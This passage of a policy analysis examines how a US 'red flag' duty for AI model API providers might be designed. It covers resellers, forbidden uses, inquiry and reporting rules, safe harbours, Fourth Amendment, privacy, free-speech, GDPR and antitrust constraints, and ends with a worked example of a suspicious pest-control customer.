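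The duty would be harder to apply to resellers. In January 2024, BIS proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and make their foreign resellers do the same. According to Baker Botts (2024), a law firm, each company would have been responsible for its resellers' compliance and would have had to certify its programme to BIS every year. A similar rule for models would stop misusers from concealing their identities by going through a reseller. But it would also hold providers responsible for checks they can't observe, and many would drop their smaller resellers as a result.

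BIS appears never to have finalised the proposal. President Trump revoked the 2023 order behind its AI training provisions when he returned to office in 2025, but the identity checks rested on an order he had signed himself in January 2021. The November 2026 chip rule later made some customer checks compulsory for data centres.

A better arrangement for APIs would divide the duty according to what each company can see. The provider running the model would look for signs of misuse and act on them. Resellers would only have to supply the user codes described earlier and answer the provider's questions.

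### Which uses, and how sure the provider must be

The shortest defensible list of forbidden uses would cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and attacks on critical infrastructure. These harms are the most severe, and export law already aims to prevent them. It would leave out fraud, which has far more victims, but including fraud would extend the duty to a huge number of accounts, including those of marketing firms whose emails look much like a scammer's.

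Providers would probably ask Congress to add the copying of their models to the duty. A House bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, would have the government identify foreign copiers, publish their names and consider sanctions against them. Maldonado objects in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* that the bill's definition of copying relies heavily on breaches of the provider's terms of service. A company could therefore change the reach of federal sanctions by editing its own contract. Maldonado would limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic copying. That wording would also be better for a red flag duty.

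IAPS reports that a House committee approved that bill 43 to 0 on 22 April. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

A single mental standard would not work well for every failure. If the law punished only knowing service to a misuser, providers could ignore thousands of weak flags. If it punished all carelessness, a jury that had just heard about an attack might find almost any missed sign careless. A legislature could instead set three standards:

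- knowledge, for continuing to serve a misuser
- reasonable suspicion, for failing to look into a particular account
- negligence, for having no workable system to handle flags or recognise banned customers.

The third would cover a case like the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account. A regulator would judge the system as a whole, so one missed account alone would not prove a violation.

### Who writes the red flags

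Congress could put the red flags in the statute, which would give providers certainty but leave the list out of date within months. An agency could revise its list faster. In October 2026, members of both parties proposed having the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, help counter model copying (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The work need not cost much. In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that platforms for sharing signs of copying, plus the required reports, would cost $35 million through 2031, with a workload equal to five full-time staff.

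Officials tend to choose signs that are easy to describe. Egan and Heim's list of possible "high-risk" factors includes managers affiliated with research institutions in a country of concern and internet addresses located there. Those facts are simple to check, but they would mostly identify people by where they come from.

Providers could write the flags themselves, as banks do under the identity-theft rule, because they know their own traffic better than regulators do. But a provider that wanted fewer inquiries could then write fewer flags. Publishing exact thresholds would also help misusers avoid inquiries. After American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers began splitting their deposits to stay below the limit. Similarly, if a law required an inquiry after 60 flagged requests in a week, a careful misuser would stop at 59.

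The agency could publish broad categories of red flags, such as a mismatch between a customer's declared business and its requests. Each provider would set its own thresholds and show them only to inspectors. Customers would know what kinds of conduct could raise a red flag, but they could not check whether the thresholds were sensible.

### When an inquiry is enough

A fixed checklist would let a provider prove it had done its duty, but it would also let someone planning misuse prepare the documents in advance. Egan and Heim would mostly collect evidence of who the customer is, such as proof of incorporation, a list of directors and the owners' dates of birth, and an attacker may be able to supply that too.

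Britain's export rule instead requires "all reasonable enquiries", so the effort required can grow with the danger. But a provider learns whether its inquiry was reasonable only after something has gone wrong. A statute could combine the two approaches by requiring, for the most serious uses, at least one confirmation from someone the customer doesn't control, such as the electricity company in the Northmoor example.

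Some honest customers have nobody to vouch for them, so the law would need to allow other evidence, such as a record of published research. It would also need to set a deadline for inquiries, because suspending a customer's access indefinitely is in effect a refusal.

### Refuse, restrict or report

A provider that can't resolve a red flag could close the account. This is the nearest equivalent to an exporter dropping a sale, and it is easy to enforce, but an honest customer would lose all access, even for work that raised no concerns. The provider could instead withhold only the risky kind of help. As in the Northmoor example, this is fairer to honest customers but relies more on the provider's classifiers.

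Neither response gives the government any information. A report might, and officials may hold the missing evidence, such as a customs record or an intelligence file. But bank reporting shows that reports can multiply quickly when failing to report is risky and reporting takes little effort.

US law already requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the national clearing house once they have actual knowledge of it. Under section 2258A of Title 18, fines for knowingly and wilfully failing to report can reach $1 million. The section does not require providers to monitor users or search for the material. Misuse of a model is usually harder to recognise than an abusive image, so a similar duty to report weapons-related misuse would produce either very few reports or many doubtful ones.

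The *Cloud Security Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the House on 30 June, would permit reports but not require them. The table compares it with the other approaches.

| Approach | What triggers it | Whom the company must check | Reports | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme | A customer approaches the computing threshold | The largest customers | Required for high-risk profiles | A proposal from 2023 |
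| BIS's cloud proposal | A foreign customer opens an account | All foreign customers | Required for some AI training runs | Apparently never final |
| Section 2258A | The provider learns of apparent abuse material | Nobody | Required | In force |
| Cloud Security Act | The provider suspects misuse linked to a US adversary | Nobody | Voluntary | Apparently still pending |

The second approach reaches further than it seems to, since a company can't find out which customers are foreign without asking the others too.

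### Records and safe harbours

Requiring API providers to keep every prompt for five years, as exporters must keep their records, would help investigators reconstruct slow campaigns, but it would also create an enormous store of business secrets and private conversations for hackers to steal. A legislature could instead require providers to keep only the flagged exchanges and a note of what the investigator decided. In the earlier example of 10 million accounts, 10,095 had flags, so this narrower rule would affect about 1 customer in 1,000.

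A safe harbour would tell providers when they had done enough. The one BIS proposed in 2004 would be too slow for API providers. Its 2024 cloud proposal had a more suitable idea, which was to let BIS exempt companies from the identity checks if they ran programmes to detect and respond to red flags.

The safe harbour should protect a provider that inquires properly and then decides to keep serving the customer. If it protects only refusals and reports, it makes over-compliance worse. In the earlier example, a provider with a 10 per cent chance of a penalty for serving a misuser did better financially by refusing any customer with more than a 3.2 per cent chance of misuse. If a documented inquiry cut the chance of a penalty to 1 per cent, the threshold for refusal would rise to 32 per cent.

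Providers might document inquiries without caring about the answers. Inspectors could test for this by sampling the files, and a provider could lose its protection as soon as anyone there actually knew of the misuse.

### Searching on the government's behalf

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It does not restrict a private company that searches its own servers for its own reasons, but if the government requires the company to search, a court may treat the company as a government agent.

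Section 2258A avoids most of this problem by letting providers decide whether to search. In *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), a federal appeals court held that the duty to report did not by itself make AOL a government agent when it chose to scan its users' email.

Official encouragement can be enough, though, to turn a private company's search into a government search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required railways to give workers some drug and alcohol tests and allowed them to give others. The Court treated even the optional tests as government searches, partly because regulators had removed the legal barriers to testing and made clear they wanted the results. It then upheld the tests as reasonable because of the danger to the public.

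A law ordering providers to scan every prompt would therefore face a serious legal challenge, though the government might still win by pointing to the danger of mass-casualty weapons. A duty to act only on warning signs that reach the provider would be easier to defend. Adding a strict ban on self-blinding would weaken that defence, because a provider that may not switch off its classifiers is arguably being required to search. A safe harbour open only to providers that scan could have the same effect.

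If a court found a search unlawful, prosecutors usually couldn't use the evidence, but the provider could still close the account. Foreigners abroad generally cannot rely on the Fourth Amendment, so the problem mainly concerns people who misuse models from inside the United States.

If a provider reports flagged prompts that none of its employees has read, the police may need a warrant to read them. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched a user's email attachments to known abuse images, and an officer opened files that nobody at Google had opened. A federal appeals court held that the officer needed a warrant. Other appeals courts have disagreed in similar cases, so a provider would be wise to have an employee read flagged prompts before sending them to the police.

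### What providers may tell officials

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids some online services from voluntarily disclosing the contents of customers' communications to anyone. An exception lets a provider disclose them to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Other exceptions cover disclosure with a user's consent and disclosure to protect the provider's own rights or property.

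The emergency exception fits a threat to attack a school tomorrow, but is a much weaker fit for a 10 per cent suspicion about a weapons project. Another exception covers evidence of crime that the provider obtained "inadvertently", a word that poorly describes the output of a classifier built to find such evidence.

The Act limits when providers can give records such as names and payment details to the government, but it lets them share those records with other companies. A provider may therefore be freer to tell a competitor about a suspicious payment card than to tell the Commerce Department. Congress wrote the Act for email and for firms that stored or processed other people's data, and courts have not yet settled how it applies to model APIs.

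The Cloud Security Act would remove part of this obstacle. According to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), the bill would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries. Moolenaar, the other sponsor, said the bill would "require" companies to verify users' identities, but the same announcement describes a voluntary mechanism. The bill would not help a provider that suspected an American with no foreign ties.

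Congress has lately given more attention to chips. In early December, its leaders agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

### Free speech

Strict liability for misuse is especially risky under the First Amendment. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know the books' contents. The Court reasoned that booksellers would stock only the books they had inspected, which would reduce the public's access to lawful books too. A provider liable for every harmful answer would have a similar reason to block lawful questions.

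A rule against knowingly serving particular users has better legal support. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even on peaceful subjects. The Court stressed that the law left people free to speak independently on any topic. By that reasoning, Congress could probably forbid a provider from helping a customer it knows is working for a foreign weapons programme, but a ban on discussing nuclear physics with anyone would be much harder to defend.

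Courts haven't decided whether a model's answers count as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, a federal judge declined to hold that they do at an early stage of the case. Even if they don't, customers could argue that the law restricts their right to receive information.

### Customers in the European Union

An American duty would not exempt a provider from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires a legal basis for examining personal data. A legal obligation counts as a basis only if it comes from EU or member state law, so a provider acting under an American statute would need another. The most likely is the provider's "legitimate interests", which it would have to weigh against the rights of the people whose data it examines.

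A provider often handles business customers' data as a "processor", meaning it acts on the customer's instructions. If it searches that data to meet a duty of its own, it probably becomes a "controller" for that search and takes on more obligations.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect a person. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice applied this restriction to a credit score that lenders relied on heavily. The restriction could also cover an automatic ban based on a classifier's score, at least for a freelancer who needs the account to earn a living.

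Sending reports to Washington would be harder than closing accounts. When a foreign authority demands personal data, the GDPR allows the transfer only if a treaty supports the demand or the transfer has another lawful ground. An EU or national red flag law could provide a legal basis for inquiries within Europe, but it would not automatically allow reports to Washington.

### Warning competitors

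Since a banned customer can open an account elsewhere, providers would catch more misusers if they shared warnings. Antitrust law makes them cautious, because an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer can be an illegal boycott. Chris Meserole, who runs an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had discussed how to identify copying but "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes this testimony in support of a bill that the article's writers helped develop.

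Cybersecurity companies once had the same worry. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that antitrust law should not stop them from sharing legitimate warnings. That statement could not bind private plaintiffs or the states, so Congress added a statutory exemption in 2015. Just Security argues that the 2015 law does not cover the newer risks from AI models.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress, would create a similar exemption for AI. Companies could exchange information in good faith about listed risks, which include help with weapons of mass destruction and copying by entities tied to hostile states, but not ordinary fraud. A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that security was its "exclusive purpose". That could be difficult to prove for a provider fighting a copier,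 since it is also protecting its own profits.

The bill's information-sharing part does not permit boycotts. One provider could therefore warn another about a customer, but each would have to decide separately whether to ban that customer. An agreement to act together might fit the bill's second part, which covers joint limits on the use of AI, but the companies would first have to notify the Justice Department in writing. The bill sets no waiting period, so they could in principle act the same day.

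Warnings can also spread mistakes, and the bill does not require anyone to tell the customer about a warning. If one provider wrongly flags an honest researcher and three others rely on its warning, the researcher could lose access to four models at once. Providers could reduce unnecessary disclosure with private set intersection, which Egan and Heim recommend for detecting evasion. It lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest, but it doesn't show whether an entry is wrong.

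Sponsors introduced the bill in both chambers on 23 July. FastDemocracy's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists the House version as referred to the Judiciary Committee, and neither version appears to have become law by early December.

### Two designs and one account

These choices tend to go together. A legislature worried mainly about burdens would choose something like the narrow design below, and one worried mainly about missed attacks would choose the broad one.

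| Choice | Narrow design | Broad design |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Those that run the most capable models | Also resellers and hosts of open-weight models |
| Uses | Weapons of mass destruction and attacks on critical infrastructure | Also fraud, surveillance and ordinary hacking |
| Scanning | Each provider decides | Compulsory |
| Duty to inquire | When an employee has reasonable suspicion | When a competent provider would have had it |
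| Unresolved flag | Withhold the risky help | Close the account and report it |
| Records | Flagged exchanges, for one year | The whole account, for five years |
| Safe harbour | Covers a decision to keep serving | Covers only refusals and reports |

Suppose a company called Larkfield buys access through a reseller and says it advises commercial greenhouses on pest control. In Larkfield's second month as a customer, the model provider's classifier flags nine of its requests about storing a highly toxic pesticide and spreading it through the air of a large building. Either a greenhouse adviser or someone planning a chemical attack might ask about this. An investigator puts the chance of an attack at 10 per cent.

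Under the narrow design, the provider suspends help with toxic chemicals for Larkfield's user code and sends Larkfield questions through the reseller. Larkfield names a client, who confirms that Larkfield advises it but knows nothing about this pesticide. That reply is equally likely whether Larkfield was planning a new service or an attack, so the chance that it was planning an attack stays at 10 per cent. The provider keeps the chemistry help suspended, lets Larkfield go on writing newsletters, and files its notes. It tells no one, and Larkfield could open an account with a competitor the next day. If the provider had chosen not to scan, it might never have noticed the requests.

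Under the broad design, the reseller has already checked the director's passport and the company's owners. When the inquiry fails, the provider closes the account and sends the director's name and the nine requests to the government. Officials, unlike the provider, can find out whether Larkfield has bought the pesticide. If they discover a plot inside the United States, the defence will argue that the government ordered the search. If Larkfield is honest, its director has still lost the account and is in a government file.

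For this one account, the broad design does better, because a 10 per cent chance of a chemical attack is well worth an official's time. The comparison changes across all 10 million accounts. The earlier example produced 10,095 flags for very serious misuse. If inquiries cleared 90 per cent of the honest customers and wrongly cleared 20 per cent of the misusers, 1,000 honest customers and 76 misusers would remain, so about 1 report in 14 would concern a misuser.

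The broad design also covers fraud. If 1 account in 100 commits fraud and the same error rates apply, the provider would send about 77,000 more reports, or 72 for each report about a suspected weapon or major attack. Nearly all of them would be correct, but officials would need far more staff to act on them. Requiring reports under the narrow design, without extending it to fraud, would still alert the government to Larkfield and would produce about 1,100 reports per batch.
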